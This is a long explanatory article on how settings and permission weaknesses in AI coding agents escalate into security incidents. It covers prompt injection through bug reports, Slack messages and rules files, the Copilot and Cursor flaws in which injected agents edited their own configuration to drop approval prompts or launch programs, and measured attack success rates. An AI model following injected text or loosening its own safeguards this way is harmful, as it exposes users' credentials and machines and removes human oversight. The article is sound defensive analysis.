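# How small configuration weaknesses in AI coding agents become security incidents

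## How a coding agent gets permission to run commands

A coding agent is a program in which a language model works on software by calling tools. One of those tools is usually a command shell, a text interface that can start any program on the computer. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google all work this way. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project, edits files, installs what it needs and runs the tests.

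Earlier coding assistants only suggested code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts the tools into six levels by what each can do without permission, from L0 (autocomplete) to L5 (an agent that starts maintenance work on its own). Security changes most at L3 and L4. At L3, the agent carries out actions, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine or a build server. At L4, the person stops approving each step and reviews only the finished result, often a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a shared project). The same product can work at L2 or L4, depending on its configuration.

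A configuration weakness is a setting or default that grants more trust or power than the task needs and does little harm on its own. Examples include a wildcard in a permission rule and an add-on with no fixed version. An escalation chain is a series of weaknesses in which each one gives the attacker what they need to exploit the next.

### From a request to a running command

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The model cannot touch the disk or start a program; it only produces text. Everything else falls to the harness, the software and settings around the model that decide what it reads, which tools it has and what it may do unasked. (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, use the word more narrowly, for the configuration files alone.)

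The harness first assembles the context window, the block of text that the model reads at one time. It contains the request, the conversation so far, relevant source files, error messages and any instruction file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent loads as guidance for a project. The model replies with a tool call that names the shell and a command, such as `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. The harness compares the command with its settings, then refuses it, runs it, or shows an approval prompt, which asks the user whether to run it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user can approve once, approve and not be asked again about commands of that form, or decline. If the command runs, the harness adds its output to the context window and the loop starts again.

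An agent's commands run with the user's own rights. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats this as the underlying problem, because the commands can read, change or contact anything the developer's account can. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools write outside the project folder, but Anthropic notes that an approved shell command can still write anywhere the user account can. Goel's *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for the credentials, network access and privileges that a process inherits from its environment. A developer who lets an agent run tests often also gives it access, without deciding to, to cloud keys stored in the same environment.

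### Rules, and the files they come from

Claude Code checks its permission rules in a fixed order, with deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. It applies the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule. An allow rule is a saved setting that lets matching commands run without an approval prompt. For example, `Bash(git log *)` covers any command that begins with `git log` (Bash is the shell, and git is the program that tracks changes to code). The position of the asterisk matters. `Bash(git * main)` matches every git subcommand and option before `main`, including an option that makes git start another program, even though the rule appears to cover only one branch of a project. Claude Code now warns about rules of this form.

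The rules match the text of a command, which is weaker than controlling the program itself. Anthropic cautions that a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program", because the same program can run under a different path or inside a second shell. Allow rules can approve too much. A wildcard rule for a program that runs other programs approves whatever comes after its name, and a rule for the Python interpreter has the same effect because the interpreter will execute any script. Such rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a Bash allow rule, and that most of these rules were for an interpreter or for any command at all.

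However, a rule's text alone does not determine what the rule permits. Kapner's team first counted a wildcard rule for `find`, a file-search utility, as permission to run any command, because `find` can launch other commands. Claude Code's wildcard rules do not cover that use, so the team had to withdraw 62 findings.

Rules reach the harness from several files at once. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks the sources as follows, strongest first:

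1. managed settings, which an organization deploys to its members' machines
2. options that the user types on the command line for one session
3. a project-local file with one developer's choices for one project
4. a shared project file, which travels with the repository (the project's folder of code and its history)
5. the user's own file, which applies to every project

For most settings, Claude Code uses the value from the highest-priority source that sets one. However, it merges the allow lists from all the files, so a file can add permissions but can remove another file's only with a deny rule, which blocks an allow rule from any source. When a user chooses not to be asked for a permission again, Claude Code writes an allow rule to the project-local file, and the rule applies to all later sessions in that repository.

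An attacker will care most about the shared project file, because anyone who can change the repository can change that file. Claude Code limits which settings it accepts from it. Before version 2.1.257, a repository could turn on the mode that skips approval prompts, but it no longer can. The repository's allow rules take effect only after the user accepts the trust dialog, a one-time prompt shown when a folder is opened to confirm that the user trusts its contents. Its deny and ask rules take effect immediately because they only add restrictions.

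OpenAI describes two layers of control in Codex. The sandbox mode limits what a command can technically do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask for permission. A sandbox is an operating-system boundary that limits which files and network addresses a process can reach. Rules for particular command prefixes determine whether matching commands can run outside the sandbox freely, only after a prompt, or not at all. For organizations, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates requirements, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can change during a session. A safe default therefore protects users only if they don't change it.

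In current versions of Claude Code, an interactive session normally starts in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval instead. Accept-edits mode lets the agent edit, move and delete files inside the project without asking. Bypass mode skips nearly every check, and Anthropic recommends it only on isolated machines. Auto mode also suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, so a wildcard rule for Python has no effect until the user returns to Manual mode.

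### Code that arrives with the project

Some configuration settings start programs directly. A hook is a command the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. Teams use hooks for routine chores and to check or block tool calls. In Claude Code, a hook that approves a call cannot override a deny or ask rule. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Many MCP servers run on the developer's machine, where the harness starts them with a command from a configuration file that may come with the repository. Anthropic does not audit the security of any MCP server, including those in its own directory.

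On a developer's laptop, most of these mechanisms take effect in a new repository only after someone accepts the trust dialog, but on a build server nobody is present to answer it. Services such as GitHub Actions run a project's automated jobs on a temporary machine called a runner, and a job may include a coding agent. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* pointed out in May 2026 that Claude Code never shows the trust dialog in these unattended runs. Since version 2.1.302, an unattended run with no permission mode set starts in Manual mode and denies any call that would need approval. This default is cautious, but whoever sets up the job must write allow rules in advance for commands that nobody has seen yet. The default also does not cover hooks. Anthropic advises users to decide what may run before they start an unattended session in someone else's repository, and offers options that exclude the project's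 settings or turn off its hooks.

The stakes can also be higher on a runner, because build jobs often hold production credentials and permission to deploy software. Goel describes these jobs as amplifiers of privilege because an agent confined to a container can trigger a job that has far more access than the container does.

### Two routes to an unwanted command

Untrusted input is any text or file that an outsider can write and that the agent or its harness will read. It can lead to a command in two ways.

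On the model route, the outsider uses prompt injection, which is text in untrusted input that a model follows as if its user had given the instruction. Simon Willison helped coin the term in 2022 and took the name from SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also mixes trusted and untrusted text (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). The harness joins the user's request, the project's files and the output of tools into one sequence of tokens, and nothing reliably marks whose instructions the model should follow. The problem is worse in software projects because README files legitimately tell readers to run installation commands. As Jha and colleagues observe, a filter therefore cannot simply treat instructions in documentation as hostile.

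An injection can change which commands the model generates but not which ones the harness permits, because the harness enforces its permission rules regardless of what is in the model's context. A deny rule is therefore a check on the command itself, while a line in CLAUDE.md that forbids the command works only if the model follows it.

How often injections succeed depends heavily on the software around the model. Goel planted instructions in repository files and tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools and no defenses. The agent acted outside its task in nine runs out of ten. By contrast, when Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 scenarios ten times each, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The attacks in that test were tuned against an older Claude model, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers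 who adapt to the current ones. Willison asked for more independent confirmation. He doubted that any classifier could catch an attack in which a third-party package's instructions for running the tests include a plausible preliminary step that downloads a second, malicious package.

On the harness route, the harness itself runs something from a file before the model acts. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) demonstrated this in two products. In Codex, a project's configuration could define an MCP server, which Codex started as soon as the trusted project opened. In Claude Code, a project's settings could change where the system looks for programs, so when Claude Code automatically called git at startup, it ran a substitute that came with the repository. In both cases the user had already accepted the trust dialog, but neither required a response from the model or an approval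 prompt.

The two routes need different fixes. Making the model harder to persuade doesn't secure the harness route, because the model doesn't decide what runs there. Stricter rules about when project files take effect won't stop an attacker from persuading the model through a bug report. A sandbox may cover only one route, since hooks and the commands that start MCP servers often run outside it.

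### The conditions for escalation

Four conditions usually hold when a configuration weakness becomes an incident: an outsider controls something the agent or harness reads, a command can run without effective review, something valuable is accessible, and there is a way to send it out or alter it.

Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are presumably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one approval prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. These results call for some caution, because the testers were not working on their own code or machines and Anthropic was making the case for a product change. But the refusal rate also fell within sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after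 50 or more prompts, and a lack of personal stake does not explain that decline. An approval prompt provides little review if a tired user accepts it by reflex. The 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier allowed also matters, because an attacker can keep trying.

Three of the four conditions correspond closely to what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak private data to anyone who can get it to read their text. His example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read strangers' public bug reports, open private repositories, and publish their contents in a pull request. He argues that the dependable defense is to remove one of the three, usually external communication, and that filters which catch most attacks are not enough.

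Willison framed the trifecta around tools with particular functions, such as reading email or fetching a page. A shell is more general. It can supply two parts of the trifecta by itself, since a single command can read any file the user can read and contact any address the machine can reach. Someone who checks an agent's list of tools for a risky combination may therefore see only one entry. A shell can also do damage without sending anything off the machine. It can delete work, install a program that starts at the next login, or slip a change into source code that colleagues will later run. This is why the fourth condition includes altering things as well as sending them out, and why review of individual commands is a separate condition.

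### One chain on a laptop

A developer is fixing a bug in an open-source library. She works in Manual mode but had already written an allow rule for the Python interpreter so that the agent wouldn't keep asking for permission to run it. A file in the project folder holds an access token for her company's cloud account, and her laptop can connect to any address on the internet. This setup is not unusual and usually does no harm.

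She asks the agent to look at a bug report from a stranger. Along with real details, the report contains a passage disguised as steps to reproduce the bug. The model treats the passage as part of the task and proposes a Python command. The command matches the allow rule, so it runs without an approval prompt. The script reads the token and sends it to an address the stranger controls, without any program in the process malfunctioning.

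A deny rule for the token file does not solve the problem. It stops Claude Code's own file tools and the common shell commands that name the file, but according to Anthropic, it does not stop a Python script that opens the file itself. Deleting the interpreter rule is better because it restores the approval prompt, though the protection then depends on how carefully she reads the prompt.

Now suppose she leaves both of those alone and changes one sandbox setting, so that the agent's commands can connect only to the package registry and the code host she uses. The injection still works on the model, and the command still runs and reads the token. But the connection to the stranger's address fails, so the token stays on the laptop. OpenAI follows a similar policy when its own staff use Codex. It allows expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

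This setting limits where the script can send data, but the script could still damage files in the project. The protection also depends on which addresses are permitted. In November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor showed that Antigravity, Google's coding environment, restricted its browser tool to a default list of sites that included a public service on which anyone can log incoming requests. Willison reported that an agent following injected instructions could send stolen credentials to that service.

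## Earlier flaws that turned data or settings into commands, up to 2024

Programs were running outsiders' text as commands decades before any contained a language model. Two of the oldest flaws of this kind, SQL injection and shell command injection, have a remedy that works wherever developers apply it, but language models have no equivalent.

### Text that a parser reads as code

SQL is the language in which most programs query databases. Suppose a bank's website looks up a balance by pasting the customer's surname into this query:

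`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'Smith'`

The quotation marks show where the name starts and stops. If the customer is called O'Brien, the apostrophe closes the quotation early. The database reads the name as O, tries to parse `Brien'` as more SQL, and returns an error. Here the apostrophe changes the structure of the query by accident. An attacker does this on purpose and writes valid SQL after the apostrophe, which the database then executes.

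The remedy is the parameterised query, the first choice in the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security. The program sends the query with a question mark in place of the name and supplies the name separately. The database parses the query before it handles the name, so the visitor's text is never parsed as SQL and cannot alter the query. The database then looks for a customer whose name exactly matches that text, including any apostrophe.

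The older approach was to remove or escape dangerous characters in the text first. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2024) call this approach brittle and easy to bypass. Filtering works only if it catches every hostile input, and parameterised queries remove that requirement.

The remedy works only for values. The slot can't hold the name of a table or column, because those are part of the query's structure. Where a visitor's choice must affect the structure, OWASP recommends redesigning the query or checking the choice against a fixed list. Developers also have to use the remedy every time. MySQL, a widely used database, introduced it in 2004. Twenty years later, CISA and the FBI were still urging manufacturers to adopt it, after attackers exploited a SQL injection flaw in a file-transfer product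 and affected thousands of organisations.

Shell command injection works the same way with a different parser. MITRE's *CWE-78*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a website that looks up internet addresses by running the program `nslookup` followed by whatever the visitor typed. The shell treats a semicolon as the end of a command, so if a visitor types a domain name, a semicolon and `ls -l`, the shell runs the lookup and then lists the files in the server's working folder. It would run any other command in that position, including a more harmful one.

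The website can prevent this by avoiding the shell. It gives the operating system the name of one program and a separate list of arguments, so the semicolon is treated as part of the domain name. A smaller problem, called argument injection, remains. The program that receives the text may interpret it as one of its own options, and some options start other programs. Command injection also persists even though the remedy is known. In July 2024, CISA (2024) described recent attacks that used it against network equipment and called the flaw long preventable.

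MITRE distinguishes this case from a program that lets outside input choose the entire command. A coding agent's shell tool is built to accept an entire command, which the model writes. There is no fixed program with a separate place for data, so separating the arguments would achieve little. If the model follows an injected instruction, the attacker has already chosen the command before any parser handles it.

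### A program that uses its authority for the wrong person

Parameterised queries do not stop a customer from replacing their own account number with someone else's. OWASP points out that the new number is valid data, and that the application may be authorised to read the account even if the customer is not. The flaw is that the program uses its own authority to read the account instead of the customer's.

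Hardy (1988) named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*. His example happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission to write to files in a system folder so that it could record usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

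Every program handled the file name as data, and no text became code. Hardy argues that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when Tymshare added the licence. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The licence was a configuration weakness that did no harm until a customer supplied the right file name.

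Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer's permissions and its own licence, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two, but some programs needed more than two sources. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The idea has since returned in designs for AI agents.

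A coding agent similarly acts with the developer's authority on text from many people. Goel describes an in-house agent with company-wide credentials, which an employee can ask to fetch code from a repository the employee cannot open. He suggests limiting the agent's token to the permissions of the person asking. This would block the employee's request but not instructions in a stranger's bug report, because the agent reads the report for a developer who does have access.

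### Installing a package or opening a folder

Developer tools added another difficulty. They ran code on occasions when most people thought they were only copying or viewing files.

npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, downloads the libraries that a project needs, along with the libraries that those need in turn. Until July 2026 it also ran, by default, any install script that came with them, using the developer's own rights. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) estimates that a "vanishingly small number" of packages need such scripts, mostly to compile C or C++ code.

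In January 2016 Sam Saccone warned npm that a worm could spread through its packages. CERT Coordination Center's *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016) describes the steps. An infected package's script runs on a developer's machine, where the developer is usually still logged in to npm. The script uses that login to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages. Many other projects accept small updates automatically, so their developers install the infected versions next. Package scripts, persistent logins and automatic updates were each reasonable conveniences, but together they could let one infected package infect many others.

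npm replied within a week that the feature worked as intended. In its published statement, it said that it had weighed security against utility and that predicting what a script would do was akin to the halting problem, a question that no program can answer in general. It would rely on stopping publication during an outbreak and withdrawing infected packages. Users who were uncomfortable with that could set an option called `ignore-scripts`. npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability* added that the company could not guarantee that packages on its registry were safe.

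npm was right that nobody can reliably sort good scripts from bad ones automatically. But there was a third choice besides filtering the scripts and running them all, which was to run none until the developer had named the packages that needed them. It took about a decade for that to become the default. In 2018 someone compromised eslint-scope, a package with 59 million downloads, and added a script that tried to spread to other authors. According to jamie.build's *How to build an npm worm*, a bug in the script stopped it. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud did spread. Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages, and the worm published the credentials it stole on GitHub.

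pnpm, a rival package manager, had turned off dependencies' install scripts in January 2025. npm followed with version 12, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July 2026 (GitHub owns npm). The developer now approves individual packages, and npm saves the list in a file that belongs to the project.

The same release closed a gap in the workaround from 2016. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that a dependency fetched directly from a Git repository could include a settings file that substituted another program for git, allowing the dependency's code to run even if the developer had turned on `ignore-scripts`. npm now refuses such dependencies unless the developer allows them.

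Version 12 blocks only dependencies' scripts. blog.stephane-robert.info's *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code* notes that the project's own scripts still run, so running `npm install` in a stranger's repository can still execute the stranger's commands. Malicious code in a library can also run later, when the program loads the library. Both cases matter for coding agents, which routinely install packages and run tests.

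Code editors had a similar problem with the folders they opened. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code lets a team define tasks, such as building the project, in a file inside the repository. Anyone who clones the repository also gets the tasks, and Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* warns that they could unknowingly run a malicious one. A task can also be set to start when the folder opens.

Even a setting that looks like plain text can end up in a command. In July 2021 Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Visual Studio Code maven.executable.options Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2021) described how the editor passed a setting for Maven, a Java build tool, to a system call without checking it properly. Microsoft fixed that flaw, but other settings, such as Git's fsmonitor, are designed to name a program, so they have no faulty check to fix.

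Microsoft's general answer for Visual Studio Code was the trust dialog, which it introduced in version 1.57 in 2021. According to How-To Geek, a user who trusts the folder gets the normal editor. A user who declines gets Restricted Mode, which still lets them read the code but turns off features that execute the project's files.

Microsoft had included a similar prompt in the 2002 version of its larger product, Visual Studio, and revised that one in 2021 as well. Microsoft (2021) conceded that deciding whether to trust source code is hard and often means inspecting it by hand. It added that, from a security point of view, building code is equivalent to executing it. Restricted Mode is useful because it lets someone inspect a project before deciding whether to trust it, but once they agree, the dialog has no further effect.

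Attackers adapted by giving developers a reason to accept the trust prompt. In a campaign that The Hacker News (2026) linked to North Korea, fake recruiters asked developers to clone a repository and open it as part of a job assessment. Trend Micro found that a task in the repository ran as soon as the victim accepted the prompt. In Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code team member blames user trust decisions in repo-based attacks* (2026), a member of the VS Code team who uses the name Tyriar replied that turning off automatic tasks by default would not have protected these users, because code in a trusted folder can run in other ways.

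Tyriar was right about the mechanism, but his answer relies heavily on one click to trust the folder. A job applicant has to trust the folder to debug the assignment, and that doesn't require a task to start automatically. Turning off automatic tasks would at least have made the attacker wait for the applicant to take a second action.

### Outsiders' code in jobs with the project's token

The same conflict arises in build services, which run code automatically. Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub, and maintainers want to test the change before they spend time on it, which means running an outsider's code. So when a change comes from an outsider's copy of the repository, GitHub's ordinary trigger for these test jobs, `pull_request`, withholds the project's secrets and gives the job a read-only token.

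This was too strict for chores such as labelling a proposal or commenting on it. In August 2020 GitHub added a second trigger, `pull_request_target`, which runs the project's own version of the workflow with access to its secrets and, in many projects, a token that can change the repository. This is safe as long as the job doesn't execute anything the outsider wrote. But some maintainers also used it to download and build the proposed code, so the outsider's build script ran with access to the project's secrets. This is the problem Hardy described, because the outsider's commands ran with the project's authority.

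GitHub advised maintainers to split the work into two jobs. The first builds the proposal without privileges and saves the results in a file. The second, which has the privileges, reads that file and posts the comment, but must still treat the file as untrusted input. In 2021 GitHub also began holding jobs from first-time contributors until a maintainer approved them, though this check did not cover `pull_request_target`.

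Some workflows also had a plain command injection flaw. They inserted the title or branch name of a pull request into a shell script, and GitHub substituted the text before the shell parsed the script. The fix, which resembles a parameterised query, is to store the text in an environment variable and quote that variable in the script, so that the shell treats the text as a value.

In December 2024 an attacker combined the two weaknesses against Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library. The attacker opened a pull request whose branch name contained shell commands, then tampered with files that the build service keeps between jobs. Official releases of the library went out containing a cryptocurrency miner. The remedies were known by then, but each maintainer had to find and rewrite the affected workflow, and the privileged trigger kept working in workflows that had not been fixed.

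### Why prompt injection has no parameterised query

The name "prompt injection" invites comparison with SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, warns against taking that comparison too far. David C, the NCSC technical director who wrote it, argues that security specialists who know SQL injection tend to expect a similar fix for prompt injection.

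David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be, because a language model does not separate instructions from data. A database executes instructions and stores or compares data, and a parameterised query works by enforcing that distinction. A language model receives one sequence of tokens, short pieces of text, and predicts the next one. Developers can label a passage as data, but the label is just more text used in the same prediction.

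He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could have changed its compiler to specify whose authority it was using. With a model, in his view, some risk of confusion always remains, so designers should limit the damage it can do. They should assume that an attacker who can get text to the model may gain direct use of every tool it can call. They should restrict those tools with ordinary software rather than another model, and log failed calls, since attackers usually need several attempts. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong component for it.

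David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and that websites now rarely have it. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) still ranks it second, up from third a year earlier, and ranks shell command injection ninth. Both can be true, because the ranking covers newly reported flaws in all kinds of software rather than the share of websites affected. But the persistence of SQL injection supports another part of his argument. Even when a complete remedy exists, breaches continue for years if developers must choose to apply it, and prompt injection has no complete remedy.

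Even with better labels, coding agents would need some outside text to affect what they do. The bank's website never needs a surname to change the structure of its query, but a coding agent reads an error message to decide what to do next. If the message reports a missing package, installing that package may be correct. A model that recognised outside text perfectly would still have to decide which suggestions in that text serve the user's request. The closer parallel in SQL is the table name, which cannot be passed as a parameter, so OWASP's fallback is a fixed list of permitted values. A harness that allows only certain commands works in much the same way.

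The case for relying on better-trained models is serious. A developer can reserve special tokens to mark where outside text begins and ends, and remove those tokens from anything an outsider supplies so that the outsider can't forge the boundary. Training on many examples then teaches the model to give less weight to instructions inside the marked text. David C himself cites Microsoft's finding that marking data makes injection harder. The results can be impressive, as in the test that Anthropic commissioned, where every attack failed. If security means making attacks too difficult to be worthwhile, the defense doesn't have to be perfect. Protection against SQL injection isn't perfect in practice either, because people still write vulnerable queries.

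That last comparison leaves out where the failures occur. SQL injection survives where developers did not use parameterised queries, which hold against every input. A trained model can fail even where its developers applied the defense, because an attacker can keep rephrasing until they find wording that nobody tested. This is a particular concern because most proposed defenses rely on a model's judgement, as Jha and colleagues found across 142 studies of coding tools. Training is worthwhile because it reduces the number of successful attacks, but it does not justify leaving production credentials within the agent's reach.

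Other researchers accept that the model cannot separate instructions from data, so they enforce the separation outside it. David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich with one of the first major designs of this kind, from 2025. In their system, one model plans the steps from the user's request alone, while another reads the untrusted text but cannot call tools. Outside text can then supply a value for a step in the plan but cannot add a step, which is about as close to a parameterised query as anyone has come. This design is the strongest reply to the claim that parameterised queries have no counterpart for language models. David C recommends the approach himself, since he objects to trusting the model to maintain the boundary and here ordinary code maintains it.

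Planning before the agent reads anything limits its flexibility, and coding agents need a lot of flexibility. This approach suits a task such as forwarding a document to a colleague, but it works poorly for debugging because the developer doesn't know in advance which file the error will point to or which command will come next. David C also endorses a simpler rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. If this rule were applied strictly, an agent that opened a stranger's bug report would lose its access to the shell and private files and its right to change the repository, so it could safely summarise the report but not fix the bug.

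## Agents that could loosen their own settings, 2025

In 2025, coding agents generally kept the same privileges when they read text from untrusted sources, and relied on approval prompts for protection. An agent normally had to ask before running a shell command, but several products let it change project files without asking, since editing code is its main job and a developer can undo a bad edit.

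Some files in a project contain settings for the agent. One might turn off approval prompts, and another might list programs for the harness to start. If an agent could write to those files without asking the user, an attacker who injected instructions could make it change the settings and so run any command. Hardy's compiler had a similar fault, because its permission to write in one folder also covered the billing records there.

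### Copilot and the setting that ended approval prompts

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has an agent mode in Visual Studio Code. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a flaw in this mode that was later listed in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2025-53773. Rehberger noticed that the agent created and changed project files on disk without waiting for the developer to review the changes. He then looked for settings that the editor would accept from the project folder, and found one in `.vscode/settings.json` that approved every tool call automatically. The setting was experimental, but the ordinary version of the editor included it.

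An attack started with an instruction in something Copilot would read, such as a source file, a web page or a bug report. The agent followed it and added the setting, creating the file if the project had none. Approval prompts stopped immediately, and the agent could run the attacker's shell command. Rehberger first had it open the calculator, a common harmless test that an attack can run programs, and later had it download malware that connected to a remote control server. He also tried hiding the instruction in invisible characters, but this was unreliable and models often refused it.

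Rehberger reported the flaw on June 29, 2025. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, replied that it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it in its August updates. Ari Marzouk and Persistent Security's Markus Vervier had found it independently, so it was probably not hard to find. The record at GCVE, a public database of flaws, covers Visual Studio 2022 and lists 17.14.12 as the first safe version, although Rehberger's demonstrations used Visual Studio Code.

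In a November 2025 post collected on Intruder's page about the flaw, *CVE-2025-53773*, Marzouk wrote that he had bypassed the first fix and that Microsoft had released another, under the number CVE-2025-64660. His bypass used a workspace file, a different file in which Visual Studio Code accepts many of the same settings.

### Cursor and the file that started programs

Cursor, an AI code editor, kept its list of MCP servers, with the command that starts each one, in a file called `mcp.json`. When an entry appeared there, Cursor started the server automatically. An attacker who could write to the file could therefore run a program without first turning off approval prompts.

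Cursor had partly anticipated this. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), the official record of the flaw, the agent needed approval to edit an existing dotfile (a file, often used for configuration, whose name begins with a dot) but not to create a new one. A project that had never used an MCP server was therefore more exposed than one that already had an MCP configuration file.

Writing for Aim Labs, a security research group, Abu (2025) published the flaw on August 1 in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* and named it CurXecute. In the demonstration, which SC Media described, an attacker posts a message in a public channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. A developer who has connected Cursor to Slack asks the agent to summarise her messages. The agent reads the attacker's text and adds an entry to the MCP file, and Cursor runs the command in that entry, even though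 she has not cloned a suspicious repository or installed anything new.

Aim Labs also found that Cursor wrote a suggested edit to disk before the developer had accepted or rejected it, so the command ran even if she rejected the edit. Aim Labs attributes the flaw to the timing of the approval, while MITRE's record attributes it to the missing approval for new files, but in both accounts Cursor acted on the file before anyone had approved its contents.

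Aim Security, the group's parent company, reported the flaw on July 7. Abu gives 1.3 as the version with the fix, but MITRE lists every version below 1.3.9 as allowing the unapproved writes, so 1.3.9 is the safer minimum. The flaw scored 8.6 out of 10 for severity. Cursor's advisory, which SecurityWeek quoted, described it as one that an attacker could chain with a separate prompt injection. An attacker has plenty of chances to supply that injection when the agent reads public messages. An assessment added to the official record on August 5 listed no exploitation.

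### Ordinary editor features as the last step

Marzouk spent about six months looking for the same kind of flaw in other products. In December, The Hacker News (2025) reported his results, which he named IDEsaster (an IDE is a code editor with built-in development tools). He had found more than 30 flaws, 24 of them with CVE numbers, in over ten products, including Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. He was most surprised that several of his attack chains worked on every AI editor he tested.

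In these chains, a prompt injection steers the model, the agent uses a tool that needs no approval, and a legitimate feature of the editor completes the attack. For example, an editor may let a project specify which program checks its PHP code. The agent writes a program into the project and points that setting to it, and the editor runs the program the next time it checks a file. Other features can leak data without running a new program. An editor may download the description of a JSON file's format from a web address given in the file. If the agent puts stolen text into that address, the editor sends the text to the attacker as part of an ordinary request.

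Features like these are older than coding agents, as the Maven setting from 2021 shows. They seemed acceptable because normally the only people who could change them were someone already using the machine or the author of a repository that the developer had decided to trust. The trust dialog was designed for the second case, so it doesn't protect against a setting that the agent changes later on a stranger's instructions.

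Many of the 30 flaws are the same mechanism in different products, so the total is better evidence of how widely vendors had adopted the design than of how many separate mistakes they made. The repetition also explains why individual fixes had limited effect. Each vendor could protect the file named in the latest report, but the underlying editor still had other settings that started programs.

### How often the agents followed planted instructions

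In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a test system called AIShellJack to measure how often attacks on coding agents succeed, which a demonstration alone cannot show. They wrote 314 malicious instructions based on 70 techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers do after they break in. They put each one in a coding rules file, an instruction file that developers often download from public collections. AIShellJack then opened one of five open-source projects, asked the agent to refactor the code according to the rules, and recorded the commands the agent ran.

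The team tested Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102. With Cursor choosing the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. On a single TypeScript project, the researchers also compared editors and models:

| Editor and model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
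| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Gemini was much easier to misdirect in Cursor than in Copilot, so the harness evidently mattered as well as the model. In Copilot, Gemini often ignored the planted task and ran only ordinary development commands. The researchers ran each test only once, so small differences between rows are unreliable. Elsewhere, the paper gives 73.9% for Cursor with Gemini.

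The team had turned on automatic approval in both editors and left Copilot's list of forbidden commands empty. The rates therefore measure how often a model follows malicious instructions when approval prompts are off, not how well the prompts work. Rehberger's attack on Copilot created the same condition. The attacks probably also succeeded more often because the text was in instruction files, which an agent is supposed to follow. An agent might be less likely to follow the same text in a bug report.

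The definition of success was fairly loose. An attack counted as successful if at least a fifth of the expected command's parts appeared in what the agent ran, or if any part matched beyond routine setup. Two of the researchers reviewed 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. They agreed with the automatic verdict in 99.1% of cases and judged that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action. A stricter definition would lower the success rates somewhat, but they would still be high.

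The instructions' success depended heavily on their wording. In a smaller test with 20 of the instructions, 15 succeeded with the standard template, which presented the task as compulsory and gave debugging as the reason. None succeeded when the researchers kept the debugging reason but no longer presented the task as compulsory. Changing the developer's request had little effect, even when it didn't mention the rules file. An attacker therefore has to find effective wording, but the wording that worked here was undisguised plain English.

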